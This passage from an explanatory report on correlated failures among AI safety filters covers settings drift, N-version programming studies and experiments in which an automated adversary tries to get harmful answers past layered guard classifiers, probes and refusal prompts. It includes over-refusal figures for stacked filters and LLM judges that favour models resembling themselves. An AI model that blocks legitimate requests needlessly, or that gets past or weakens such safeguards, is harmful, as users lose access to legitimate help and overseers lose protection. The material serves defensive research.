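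Security companies that monitor their customers' cloud accounts could provide better figures for AI filters. Orca Security's *2026 State of AI Security Report* (2026) uses data from more than 1,200 organisations, including how they configure AI services. The data come from a single quarter, so measuring drift would require following the same organisations for longer and recording which settings changed, in which direction, and for how long.

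### Keeping settings in line

To notice drift, an organisation needs a record of the settings it approved. According to Microsoft, an administrator on Foundry can create a policy listing the minimum controls a deployment needs to comply. For an agent, the record would have to include every checkpoint as well as the thresholds, because otherwise the 5 agents in the example would appear unchanged. The record should also name the model and its version, since a new version can bring a new classifier or default.

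Software can then compare the running settings with the record. Microsoft's ready-made policies for minimum content filtering can only report a deployment that falls short, so someone still has to read the report and act on it. Microsoft's policy on which models an organisation may use, by contrast, has an option to block a deployment.

Too many alerts can hide the important ones. Bhagvanthakur made 62 changes to a test system, of which only 8 affected security. A tool that ranked changes by severity cut the alerts from 62 to 17, or by 73%, and kept 7 of the 8 security changes, which is 87.5%, though the paper reports 94%. With only 8 such changes, the true rate could be much higher or lower. The tool missed a change to the version of the software that a program ran on, which its rules ranked as medium severity. A similar tool for AI filters might rank a missing check above a small threshold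 change, but it would also need to treat a change of model version as serious.

Automatic correction can undo a change that somebody made for a good reason, a risk that Yang and colleagues describe. Their tool instead uses AI to write valid changes back into the organisation's file. It succeeded on the first attempt in 80% of their test cases, compared with 49% for a general-purpose AI agent. A person should probably decide which changes to a filter are valid, because a tool that accepts every change would make a careless exception part of the new baseline.

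The choice of baseline also affects how similar organisations' settings become. Microsoft's configuration analyzer for email compares each customer's settings with Microsoft's own recommendations. In about a year, more than 26,000 customers used it to make 290,000 changes, according to Saini. The changes probably removed many dangerous exceptions, but they also moved those customers towards the same settings. Comparing each organisation's settings with the ones it had approved would catch drift without making organisations more alike.

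Expiry dates remove exceptions that people have forgotten. Microsoft says that in its email service, exceptions for domains, addresses and files normally end 45 days after the filter itself starts classifying the item as clean, though administrators can instead choose a date up to 30 days ahead. Exceptions for spoofed senders, who appear to write from someone else's address, never expire. An AI filter could also use expiry dates, so that a threshold loosened during an emergency would return to normal after a month unless somebody renewed the change. The organisation would need a warning beforehand, or the expiry could cause many false blocks at once.

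A vendor can also stop honouring dangerous exceptions. In December 2020, Microsoft began doing this for emails it was highly confident were phishing. According to Saini, mail flow rules, which let administrators redirect or exempt messages, accounted for about 60% of the remaining problem. Microsoft left these rules until last because some customers used them deliberately, for example to send staff fake phishing emails as training. It first built a separate feature for those customers, and it now ignores the rules for malware and high-confidence phishing. This protects customers from their old mistakes, but makes them more dependent on Microsoft's classifier being right.

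Central enforcement prevents many kinds of drift. It follows Birman and Schneider's reasoning that experts should prepare one secure setup and copy it. Since April 2026, an administrator on Bedrock has been able to impose a guardrail on all of an organisation's accounts, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management*. The accounts can't change the imposed version, and by default AWS prevents anyone from deleting a guardrail while it is imposed.

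Settings can still drift. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock policies*, an administrator can exempt some models, and an exemption made for a trial could outlast the trial. The administrator can also let developers mark which text the guardrail should check. The guardrail then checks nothing in system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, unless the developer has marked something. The policy specifies one version of a guardrail in each region where AWS runs its servers, so an administrator who improves the guardrail has to update every region or leave some accounts on the old settings.

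Central enforcement also creates a new way for all of an organisation's Bedrock applications to fail at once. According to AWS's *Best practices for using Amazon Bedrock policies*, every Bedrock call across the target organisation fails if the policy contains an incorrect or malformed guardrail identifier. A bank with 200 accounts could lose all its Bedrock chatbots and agents because of one typing mistake, including those whose own filters were working properly. Other organisations would be unaffected because they have their own policies. AWS recommends attaching a new policy to a few accounts first and checking which settings apply there, so that a mistake affects only those accounts.

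## Tests of whether independently built systems fail together

An organisation can buy a filter from another company to avoid sharing everyone else's blind spots, but this helps only if the new filter fails on different inputs. Safety engineers have faced a similar problem since the late 1970s, when some proposed having several teams write the same program separately. Researchers have since looked for shared failures in programs, operating systems and AI models, and found them in all three, though some pairs of systems shared almost none.

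### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In N-version programming, N teams write the same program without talking to each other. A computer runs all the versions and accepts the majority answer. If three versions each fail once in 1,000 runs and their failures are independent, two or more will fail together about three times in a million runs. Airbus used a pair of separately written programs to control the flaps on its A310, and Swedish State Railways used a pair to control signals, which turned red if the programs disagreed.

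Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Working from the same requirements, 27 students at two universities, one in Virginia and one in California, each wrote a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million more tests and checked the answers against a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

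Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. Given these individual failure rates, if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests. They did so on 1,255, about ten times as many. On two of the tests, eight programs failed together.

Programs written far apart still failed together. One of the Virginia programs failed 323 times, and a California program failed on every one of those tests, even though the California program failed on fewer than one test in 1,000 overall. Other pairs behaved almost as if they were independent. Another Virginia program failed 1,149 times but shared only 15 of those failures with the least reliable California program, when chance alone would have produced about 11. An average over all pairs is therefore a poor guide to any particular pair, and a customer choosing a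 second filter needs to know how often it fails together with the first.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others checked for only one of the two angles (0 and 180 degrees) at which three points form a straight line. Knight and Leveson thought these mistakes came from programmers misunderstanding the same difficult mathematics, not from the requirements.

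### Some inputs are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already worked out why separate teams might fail together. Let *θ*(*x*) be the share of all the teams who might have written the program whose version would fail on input *x*. If we pick a team and an input at random, the chance of failure is the average of *θ*. If we pick two teams, the chance that both fail is the average of *θ*², which is always at least as large as the square of the average:

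P(both fail) = (average *θ*)² + variance of *θ*

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, programs by randomly chosen teams will fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if the teams have never met.

Suppose that 90% of harmful requests are easy to recognise, and only 1% of the filters that companies might build would miss each one. The other 10% are hard, perhaps because they look like ordinary medical questions, and 41% of filters would miss each of those. The average filter then misses 5% of harmful requests. If two filters failed independently, both would miss 0.25% of harmful requests. Instead, both miss about 1.7%, and a request that gets past one filter has a 34% chance of getting past the other. This can happen even if the companies share no data or code.

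Eckhardt and Lee used hypothetical numbers to show how much shared failures could matter for N-version programming. In their example, the average program fails twice in 10,000 runs, and no input causes more than 10% of programs to fail. A majority vote among five programs reduces failures about a hundredfold, but the reduction would be more than 100,000-fold if the programs failed independently. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion takes 17 programs, instead of the five needed if failures were independent.

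Adding programs to a majority vote makes a wrong result more likely on any input that more than half of all programs fail on. A group of filters that blocks a request whenever any one of them flags it doesn't have this problem, though it will block more legitimate requests.

The theory describes what happens on average when teams are picked at random. Eckhardt and Lee pointed out that two particular programs could fail on entirely different inputs, and so fail together less often than if their failures were statistically independent. A vendor might achieve something like this by training its filter on requests that rival filters miss.

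### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a UCLA computer scientist who had championed N-version programming, thought the 1986 experiment had tested a careless version of it. He and several of his former students argued that the programs were small, the testing was inadequate, and a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They cited their own study of six programs in six programming languages, in which the teams removed 82 faults before the programs were accepted and only one pair of those faults was identical.

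Knight and Leveson replied to their critics in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after they first presented their results. They wrote that their programs failed on average 0.07% of the time, while those in one of the earlier UCLA studies failed 27% of the time, though that study may have used harder tests. The six-language study had counted identical faults but hadn't tested whether the programs failed on the same inputs. The same input can trigger faults in unrelated parts of two programs, so programs without identical faults can still fail together. Testing after acceptance uncovered five faults in that study, two of which were an identical pair, which suggests that shared faults may be the most likely to survive testing.

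Knight and Leveson also questioned whether the UCLA programs were diverse. The requirements for the six-language study ran to 64 pages and specified many of the algorithms, so the programmers had less freedom to differ. Knight and Leveson's own requirements let programmers choose their methods.

The best support for their result came from another experiment, in which a NASA-led group that included one of the critics, John Kelly, ran 20 programs on 921,000 tests. The group also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. The objection that the programmers were students is harder to dismiss, since nobody had repeated the experiment with professionals. But one participant with more than ten years of professional experience wrote a program whose failures were correlated with those of a student who had none.

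Diversity still helped in both experiments:

| | Knight and Leveson | NASA-led group |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 27 | 20 |
| Average failure rate of one program | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| Average failure rate of three programs voting | 0.004% | 0.02% |
| Improvement | About 18-fold | 30-fold |

If the failures in the 1986 experiment had been independent, three programs would have failed only about once in a million times, an improvement of more than 600-fold. Knight and Leveson objected to relying on N-version programming for extreme reliability, but they never concluded that it was useless. They also complained that hardly anyone had checked whether the same money would do more good if spent on testing a single program. A company considering a second filter could likewise ask whether the money would do more good if spent on improving its first.

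Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when software is as reliable as aircraft need, failures are too rare for any experiment to justify assuming that separately built versions fail independently. AI filters are much easier to study. If two filters each miss a few percent of harmful requests, testing both on a few thousand such requests is enough to show whether they tend to miss the same ones.

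According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have begun experimenting with the old idea of writing many versions of one program, now that AI can write them at low cost. If a single AI model writes all the versions, though, they may share even more mistakes than the students' programs did.

### Flaws shared between operating systems

Knight and Leveson's programs were at most about a thousand lines long. In *Analysis of OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance*, Garcia, Bessani and colleagues (2013) studied much larger products. They looked for shared flaws in 11 operating systems from four families (Windows, Linux, Solaris and BSD), using records from 1994 to 2011 in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, which lists the products each security flaw affects. After removing duplicates and entries that were too vague or that vendors disputed,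 they counted how many of the remaining 2,270 flaws affected both systems in each pair.

| Pair | Flaws in the first | Flaws in the second | Flaws in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows Server 2003 and 2008 | 560 | 334 | 282 |
| Debian and Red Hat (both Linux) | 213 | 444 | 66 |
| OpenBSD and FreeBSD (both BSD) | 153 | 279 | 57 |
| Solaris and Windows 2000 | 426 | 495 | 10 |
| Red Hat and Windows Server 2003 | 444 | 560 | 2 |
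| NetBSD and Ubuntu | 143 | 90 | 0 |

Systems from different families had very few flaws in common. This supports the argument that Geer and colleagues made in 2003, since few recorded flaws would have affected both halves of a country that split its computers between Windows and Linux. Systems within a family could share many flaws, even when separate organisations maintained them. For example, 31% of Debian's flaws also affected Red Hat, largely because both include much of the same software.

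Garcia and colleagues repeated the count for a server without extra applications, which an attacker could reach only over a network. Debian and Red Hat then shared 13 flaws instead of 66. Most of the remaining shared flaws affected only two systems, but one affected six. That flaw was in how the systems handled TCP, a standard for exchanging data over the internet. The closest equivalent to TCP for filters might be a published list of harm categories that several vendors follow.

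An older version of a product sometimes provides diversity too. When Garcia and colleagues compared 17 releases of Debian and Red Hat on stripped-down servers, 85% of the possible pairs had no recorded flaw in common. But Windows Server 2008 shared 84% of its flaws with its predecessor. If an organisation keeps an old filter for diversity, that filter could therefore have nearly all of the new one's blind spots or very few.

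The records probably miss some shared flaws. Someone who finds a flaw in one system may not check the others, and less popular systems get less attention from researchers. The entry for the flaw that affected six systems didn't list Red Hat, but Red Hat acknowledged on its website that some of its releases had it. A flaw in a shared component can also appear under the component's name, where a search for operating systems won't find it.

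Other problems with the data may instead overstate how often systems fail together. A record may list a system that nobody has tested, and a flaw shared by two systems may need a different attack for each. Garcia and colleagues regarded their results as encouraging but not definitive. They also summarise a separate analysis of 2,356 security notices from another US government source, which covered all kinds of software, not just operating systems. It found that 21% of the notices involved more than one vendor.

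### Shared data and shared base models

Trained classifiers have no lines of code to inspect for a common flaw, so researchers compare their mistakes. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) tested whether models that share training data or a base model are more likely to fail the same people. They divided the rate at which every model got the same person wrong by the rate expected if the errors were independent. A result of 1 means no more shared failure than chance would produce.

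To test the effect of sharing training data, the researchers trained models to make predictions about people, such as whether a German borrower was a good credit risk or whether an American had health insurance. They compared models trained on the same people's records with models that were each trained on different people's records from the same source. Sharing records generally, but not always, made the models more likely to fail the same people.

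The models were almost equally accurate in both arrangements, so a customer who compared only accuracy wouldn't have noticed the difference. The gap between the arrangements also closed as the datasets grew, because large samples from one source resemble each other. If filter vendors all collect examples from the same public websites, collecting them separately may therefore add very little diversity. This fits the proof by Cohen and colleagues that retraining cannot supply what a dataset lacks.

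Sharing a base model had less predictable effects. Bommasani and colleagues trained models to tell whether celebrities in photographs were wearing earrings or a necklace. They built some of the models on CLIP, a general-purpose image model, and trained others from scratch. To their surprise, the models trained from scratch were the most likely to fail on the same photographs. They suspect that these models all learned the same quirks of the celebrity photographs because they had seen no other images, while CLIP's much broader training protected the others.

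For both photographs and text, the results were more alike when the researchers left the base model unchanged and trained only a simple final layer on top than when they retrained the whole model. Two vendors that start from the same base model might therefore end up with fairly different filters if both retrain it thoroughly. But the models in these experiments had different tasks, such as spotting earrings and spotting necklaces, and two filters that look for the same harms could easily be more alike.

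### Language models that agree on wrong answers

Many newer filters are themselves language models, so it matters whether language models from different companies make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and 12,032 questions and the other with 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often both picked the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

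On the larger leaderboard, pairs of models agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the smaller one, they agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Some of this agreement may come from the questions rather than the models, since a question can have one especially tempting wrong answer.

Models from the same company agreed more often, but only by about 7 percentage points on the larger leaderboard and 2 on the smaller one. Accuracy mattered more. On the smaller leaderboard, the results imply that two models of average accuracy from different companies would agree on about 60% of their shared errors, rising to about 74% if both were one standard deviation more accurate than average.

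The most striking pair was a Google model and a model from Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses. Both were wrong on about 22% of all questions, and on those they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. Agreement this close suggests the models are connected, and a customer who bought both for variety would have gained almost nothing.

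These percentages don't apply directly to filters. They measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, but a filter can be wrong about a harmful request in only one way, by failing to block it. The relevant measure for filters is how often two of them are wrong about the same request.

Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation comes closer to this. They had 20 language models rate how well applicants suited a job, and each simulated firm interviewed the top quarter according to its model. If all the firms used the same model, 75% of applicants would get no interviews. When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. If the firms had chosen applicants at random, only 0.3% would have got none. Using different models therefore helped a lot, but far less than independence would have. Some of the 20% may have been rejected correctly because they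 didn't suit the job.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions by chance, so high agreement between good models isn't necessarily a sign of similarity. Their measure, called CAPA, is

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

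A score of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and a score of 1 means they agree completely. CAPA also accounts for each model's confidence in its answers, but for yes-or-no decisions it depends only on how often two models are right or wrong together, so it would suit filters well. The two imaginary filters that each miss 5% of harmful requests, and both miss the same 1.7%, would score about 0.3.

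Goel and colleagues used CAPA to study AI judges, language models that mark other models' answers. They tested nine judges on 39 models and found that judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for the models' real accuracy. One Qwen judge marked a smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and a larger Llama model as 67%, although the Qwen model scored 41% on a multiple-choice version of the test and the Llama model 51%. A filter that checks a chatbot's answers does a similar job, so it might miss more of the chatbot's mistakes if the two models are alike.

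Goel and colleagues compared more than 100 models whose weights are public. They report on the project's website that as models became more capable, their mistakes became more similar to those of equally capable models from other developers. Kim and colleagues found the same tendency with a different measure. The models in both studies are now well out of date, so neither study can show how similar the errors of today's best models are.

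*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) suggests that independently built models still tend to fail together. The study had nine language models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. A hundred people had labelled each item, which provided a reliable standard for comparison. Together, the nine judges carried only about as much information as 2.2 independent ones, and no way of weighting their votes could raise that number to three. If every pair of judges were equally correlated, each pair's correlation would be about 0.39.

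### Buying a second vendor's filter

None of these studies tested commercial AI filters, which later experiments cover, but together they make independent failure a poor starting assumption. Two filters with different brand names may share training data, a base model or a definition of harm. Even if they share none of these, some requests are harder to recognise than others.

Filters may also vary more than the students' programs did, because all 27 students worked from one set of requirements, while filter vendors write their own. Microsoft and Google, for example, grade content by different measures, so their filters may well have trouble with different requests.

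A customer can test whether two filters fail together by running both on the same set of harmful requests. Suppose each filter misses 100 of 2,000 requests. If the filters are independent, about five requests will get past both. If they differ only as much as the filters in the example of easy and hard requests, about 34 will. The second filter would still be worth having, because it would stop about 66 of the 100 requests that the first one missed. A third filter would reduce the number that get through to about 14. The customer would also need to count how many legitimate requests each added filter blocks.

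The number of shared misses matters more than the correlation. If the two best filters each miss 40 of the 2,000 requests and have half of their misses in common, 20 requests will get past both. These filters share a larger fraction of their misses than those in the example with 34 shared misses, but fewer requests get past both.

A test like this can also miss a weakness that both filters share with the test. Knight and Leveson acknowledged that if all 27 programs and the program used to check them had contained the same mistake, the experiment wouldn't have revealed it. If two vendors and the people who assemble the test requests all leave out the same kind of harm, both filters may let it through and nobody will count it as a miss. Test requests from people who work with different languages, or who have seen different kinds of misuse, would make this less likely.

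## Experiments on layered AI filters

The more often a second filter misses the same inputs as the first, the less it helps a company. Most experiments so far have studied layered filters, but the same statistics apply to filters at different organisations.

### The chance of passing two filters

If two filters miss harmful inputs at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the chance that a harmful input gets past both is

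P(both miss) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the filters' misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent, 1 if the filters always miss the same inputs, and negative if a miss by one filter makes a miss by the other less likely.

If two filters each miss 10% of harmful inputs and their misses are independent, 1% get past both. If the correlation between their misses (*ρ*) is 0.5, the share rises to 5.5%. The second filter then stops only 45% of what gets past the first, instead of 90%.

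A low correlation can be misleading when one filter is much better than the other. If one misses 2% of harmful inputs and the other misses 20%, the correlation between their misses, *ρ*, can't be higher than about 0.29. At that value the weaker filter misses everything that the better one misses, so adding it gives no extra protection.

### Seven safeguards around one model

The most detailed experiment on layering is in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, released August 2026, revised November 2026). Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B and later repeated the work on Llama-2-7B. Both are small language models from 2023. An automated adversary tried to get harmful answers to 100 requests, adapting its attempts to whichever safeguard it faced. They ran the main tests three times.

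The safeguard most like a commercial filter was a guard classifier, a language model trained to recognise harmful text. Two others were statistical checks for unusual text, and two were probes, which look for signs of harm in the model's internal activity. The remaining two changed what the model received. One added an instruction encouraging it to refuse, and the other gave it several altered copies of a request and used the majority result.

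Alotaibi and Ahmed asked whether the same requests are vulnerable behind different safeguards, whether the safeguards fail on the same input, and how much the safeguards let through when combined. These questions can have different answers because an adversary might get one request past two safeguards by wording it differently for each, without finding any wording that gets past both.

To see whether the same requests were vulnerable under different safeguards, they had the adversary attack each safeguard separately. On Vicuna, the correlations between pairs of safeguards ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, excluding the guard classifier, which the adversary rarely beat. When the adversary attacked the model with no safeguard, the results of two separate runs had an average correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards exceeded that by more than 0.03, well within the variation between runs. The experiment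 therefore gives no evidence that any pair failed on the same requests more than would be expected from repeating the attack on an unprotected model.

This doesn't mean that the safeguards failed independently. Some requests were easier to get answered than others, much as some inputs in the earlier software experiments were harder to handle. These differences between requests accounted for 71% of the average correlation on Vicuna by one estimate and 83% by another. On Llama-2, the first method gave only 34%.

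The comparison with an unprotected model was also much less certain on Llama-2, because the adversary succeeded on only about 15 of the 100 requests. After two runs, the correlation for the unprotected model was 0.50, and no pair of safeguards exceeded it. A third run lowered the average to 0.30, and eight pairs then exceeded it. Anyone repeating this kind of test would need several baseline runs.

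### Filters that fail together because they do nothing

Next, Alotaibi and Ahmed tested 800 of the adversary's final inputs on every safeguard. On Vicuna, one of the statistical checks and one of the probes blocked none of them. The two therefore had a correlation of exactly 1, which would normally suggest that they have the same blind spots, but each also had a correlation of 1 with using no safeguard.

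Two filters that were switched off would give the same result, so a comparison of filters should include the unprotected model to show whether the filters have any effect.

A filter that blocks many inputs may still offer little protection. On Llama-2, one probe blocked 514 of the 800 inputs, but the model gave harmful answers to almost the same inputs with the probe as without it. Most of the inputs the probe blocked would not have drawn harmful answers anyway. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran this part of the experiment only once, so its exact figures are less reliable than the others.

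### What the assembled stack let through

Finally, the adversary attacked several layers at once. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared its success with a prediction based on the separate tests. The prediction was the number of requests on which the adversary had beaten every layer individually.

| Model and layers | Predicted success of the adversary | Best single layer | Assembled stack |
|---|---|---|---|
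| Vicuna, two statistical checks | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Vicuna, two probes | 67% | 73% | 75% |
| Vicuna, six layers without the guard classifier | 47% | 65% | 57% |
| Vicuna, all seven layers | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| Llama-2, six layers without the guard classifier | 1% | 5% | 6% |

On Vicuna, the six layers together let through 57% of the requests. They did better than the best single layer, but by less than half as much as predicted. None of the four pairs tested did better than its stronger layer. On Llama-2, the six layers together did no better than the best single layer.

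Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to layers affecting each other. Randomness in the attacks probably explains some of it too, because the adversary doesn't succeed on exactly the same requests every time. With no safeguard, the adversary succeeded 74% of the time on Vicuna, and the results of two runs had a correlation of 0.62. From these figures, the formula gives a probability of about 67% that both runs succeed on a given request. A company using this method could predict that two layers that did nothing would cut attack success from 74% to 67%.

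The statistical checks come close to this case, since they blocked almost none of the 800 inputs. The predicted success rate against the pair was 65%, but the adversary succeeded 72% of the time. Whatever causes the gap, a company has to test its whole stack of filters to know what gets through.

### A different adversary

The guard classifier provided nearly all of the protection in the seven-layer stack. By itself it cut the adversary's success rate on Vicuna from 74% to 3%, and adding the other six layers only reduced this to 2%.

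Alotaibi and Ahmed then tried a different kind of adversary. It made about 24 attempts per request, compared with about 720 for the original, and still got past the guard classifier 19% of the time.

| Safeguard on Vicuna | Success of the adversary with about 720 attempts | Success of the adversary with about 24 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Guard classifier | 3% | 19% |
| Added instruction to refuse | 75% | 7% |

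The new adversary succeeded only 22% of the time against the unprotected model, so the guard classifier seems to have barely hindered it. The added instruction did not help against the original adversary but cut the new one's success by about two-thirds. These figures come from separate attacks on each safeguard, so small differences may not mean much.

This is probably the study's best argument for layering. A company that tested only against the original adversary would keep the classifier and drop the instruction, leaving it with little protection against the new adversary. A vendor that chose its default settings after testing against a single kind of adversary could leave all its customers with the same gap.

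### The cost in false blocks

When a stack blocks any input that at least one layer flags, the layers' false blocks accumulate. Two filters that each wrongly block 10% of legitimate inputs will together block 19% of them if their mistakes are independent, but only 14.5% if the mistakes have a correlation of 0.5. Filters that make different mistakes can therefore catch more harmful inputs but also block more legitimate ones.

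Alotaibi and Ahmed tested 100 harmless requests written as counterparts to the harmful ones, and counted a false refusal whenever a safeguard blocked a request or the model declined to answer it. Vicuna's false refusal rate was 8% with no safeguard, 26% with the guard classifier, and 83% with all seven layers.

The separate tests had predicted 60% for the seven layers. The assembled stack refused 23 requests that no layer had refused by itself, and this happened in all three runs, so it is unlikely to be chance. Two of the layers change what the model receives, and they seem to have caused new refusals when combined with the others.

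The stack refused 398 of another 400 harmless requests, which came from a benchmark that tests for needless refusals. Most customers' questions look much less like harmful requests than these, so a stack in real use would probably refuse far fewer. A hospital or a police force might get results closer to these, because its staff often have good reasons to write about violence and drugs.

Six layers without the guard classifier refused 82% of the 100 harmless requests and still let 57% of the attacks succeed. The guard classifier alone did far better on both measures, at least against the original adversary. Adding weak layers can therefore do much more harm than good. The harm was even clearer on Llama-2, where the unprotected model refused half of the harmless requests and the seven-layer stack refused all of them.

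The exact percentages apply only to one stack around two small, old models, and only to attacks that fit in a single message. They also depend on which answers an automated grader judged harmful. One of the researchers checked 618 answers without seeing the grader's verdicts and judged more of them harmful than the grader had. Using the researcher's labels instead didn't change the finding that no pair failed together measurably more often than two runs against an unprotected model.

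All seven safeguards protected the same model in a single deployment, so the results can't show whether a bypass for a bank's filter would also work at a hospital with a different vendor's filter and a different model.

### Filters that work in different ways

A comparison of filters from several vendors suggests that the kind of filter may matter more than the vendor. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested filters that check an AI agent's actions before it takes them. One was a set of 174 rules that look for dangerous patterns in an action's text. The others were general-purpose language models asked to judge whether the action was safe. The test included 1,119 actions, 560 of which should have been blocked.

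Two of the language models each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. Both models missed the same 5.2% of actions, a correlation of about 0.43, whereas independent misses would have overlapped on about 1.1%. The rules missed more, 13.4%, but only 1.3% of the actions got past both the rules and one of the models, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

Yang expressed the results as the number of independent filters that would let through the same share of dangerous actions. On the stricter of two ways of counting misses, a pair of language models was equivalent to about 1.2 to 1.4 independent filters, while the rules and a language model together were equivalent to about 1.9 to 2.1. Pairing a model from OpenAI with one from DeepSeek was equivalent to about 1.3, no more than two models from the same company.

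An organisation that wants a second filter might therefore gain more from simple rules than from another company's language model. But rules catch only what their writer anticipated, and Yang's rules missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a collection about cloud systems and other areas they weren't written for. Yang's project also produced the rules and all three collections. On another team's collection, where every filter missed most of the dangerous actions, the failures of the rules and language models were only about halfway between completely shared and independent. None of these tests included an adversary who adapted to the filters, and someone who knew the rules could try to avoid them.

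A filter's accuracy alone was a poor guide to how much it added to the other filters. Yang expanded the rules to cover cloud systems, which cut their miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. But for any three of the language models, the expanded rules caught none of the dangerous actions that those models and the original rules had all missed.

Another experiment is relevant to the idea of giving each customer a separately trained version of one classifier. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured error correlations between language models that judge which of two answers is better. The correlation was 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges that differed only in their random training seed, and averaged 0.24 between different models. If filters behave similarly, separately trained versions would share fewer errors than identical copies, but more than filters built on different models. However, judging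 answers is a different task from blocking harmful ones, and the seed comparison involved only two judges.

### How to test diversity between organisations

A direct test would run the same inputs through many vendors' default filters and record which ones each filter missed. *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* comes close. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested the filters of three unnamed cloud platforms in early 2025. It set every filter to its strictest level, so the results don't show how the filters perform at their default settings.

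The two filters that blocked the most harmful prompts missed 11 and 9 of the 123. Unit 42 gives an example of a prompt that got past all three platforms' input filters, so these two shared at least one miss, but the totals don't show how many. If they shared only one, the correlation between their misses would be about 0.02, close to independence. If they shared nine, it would be about 0.9, and switching between them would hardly help. Publishing the result for each prompt would have shown how many misses they shared.

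Agreement rates alone don't show whether filters miss the same harmful text. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) reports that three freely available filters, LlamaGuard, WildGuard and ShieldGemma, agreed only moderately and that each was more sensitive to certain kinds of harm. This suggests that they might miss different things, but two filters can also disagree because one wrongly blocks harmless text. Measuring shared failures requires establishing which inputs are harmful and then counting the misses that filters have in common.

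The inputs should include ordinary harmful requests, legitimate requests that resemble them, and text in several languages. Researchers should also take bypasses they found for one filter and try them unchanged on the rest, because an attacker would do the same.

The vendors' different scales would complicate the comparison. According to *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), Microsoft's filter gives whole numbers from 0 to 7, Google's Model Armor gives 0 to 3, and OpenAI's gives a continuous score. Researchers could avoid converting these scores by recording only whether each default configuration blocks the input. They should report filters that are off by default separately, because two such filters would appear to share every blind spot. They could then repeat the test at medium strength to compare the classifiers.

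The researchers would also have to decide whether a warning or a referral to a person counts as a block. In Yang's experiment, one model referred many dangerous actions for human review. It missed 1.4% of dangerous actions if referrals counted as blocks and 9.8% if they didn't. The researchers should also record the version of each filter. In 50 of 112 batches, the vendor of one of Yang's models supplied a different version from the one requested.

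To interpret the results, the researchers could run each filter twice on the same inputs. If two vendors' filters shared almost as many misses as two runs of one filter, changing vendors would achieve very little. The researchers could also compare filters on requests of similar difficulty, measured by how many other filters missed each one. This might show whether shared misses come from hard requests or from something the vendors have in common, but the answer may be unclear. When Yang tried this, difficulty explained 32% to 62% of the excess shared misses, depending on how Yang measured it.

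Requests written for a test may also differ from what customers send. Vendors have the real inputs, but privacy rules often prevent their staff from reading them. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, tried using a separate AI model to estimate whether a filter's decisions were right without anyone reading the inputs. One filter was right 58% of the time on average across 13 test collections, and the best method could tell whether its decisions were right or wrong 84% of the time. Vendors might eventually use such estimates to compare filters on real traffic, though the AI model could make some of the same mistakes as the filters.

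Estimating the risk of simultaneous failure would then require combining the overlap between filters with the number of customers each filter has. Suppose several vendors have equal numbers of customers, and each vendor's filter misses 10% of harmful inputs. The table shows the average chance that an input that gets past one organisation's filter also gets past the filter at a second organisation, chosen at random from a large population.

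| Number of vendors | Independent misses | Misses with a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 55% | 78% |
| 10 | 19% | 60% |
| 25 | 14% | 57% |

With a correlation of 0.5, the chance can't fall below 55%, no matter how many vendors there are. In the earlier break-even example, a bypass would therefore still be profitable for the attacker even with 25 vendors. Yang's pairs of language models had correlations between about 0.33 and 0.60 on the stricter count, so 0.5 is plausible for filters built on such models. Only testing the vendors' own filters could show whether their correlations are this high.

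## Incidents in which a shared component failed for many organisations

Incidents can show how fast a shared failure spreads and how long a vendor takes to repair it, which the experiments on filters can't. But incidents are a poor guide to how often shared components fail compared with separate ones, because a vendor's mistake that stops thousands of organisations at once makes headlines, while nobody adds up the small failures that thousands of separate products would have had instead.

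Two well-documented cases, neither of them an attack, began with security products that the vendor updates for all its customers, as vendors of hosted AI filters do.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

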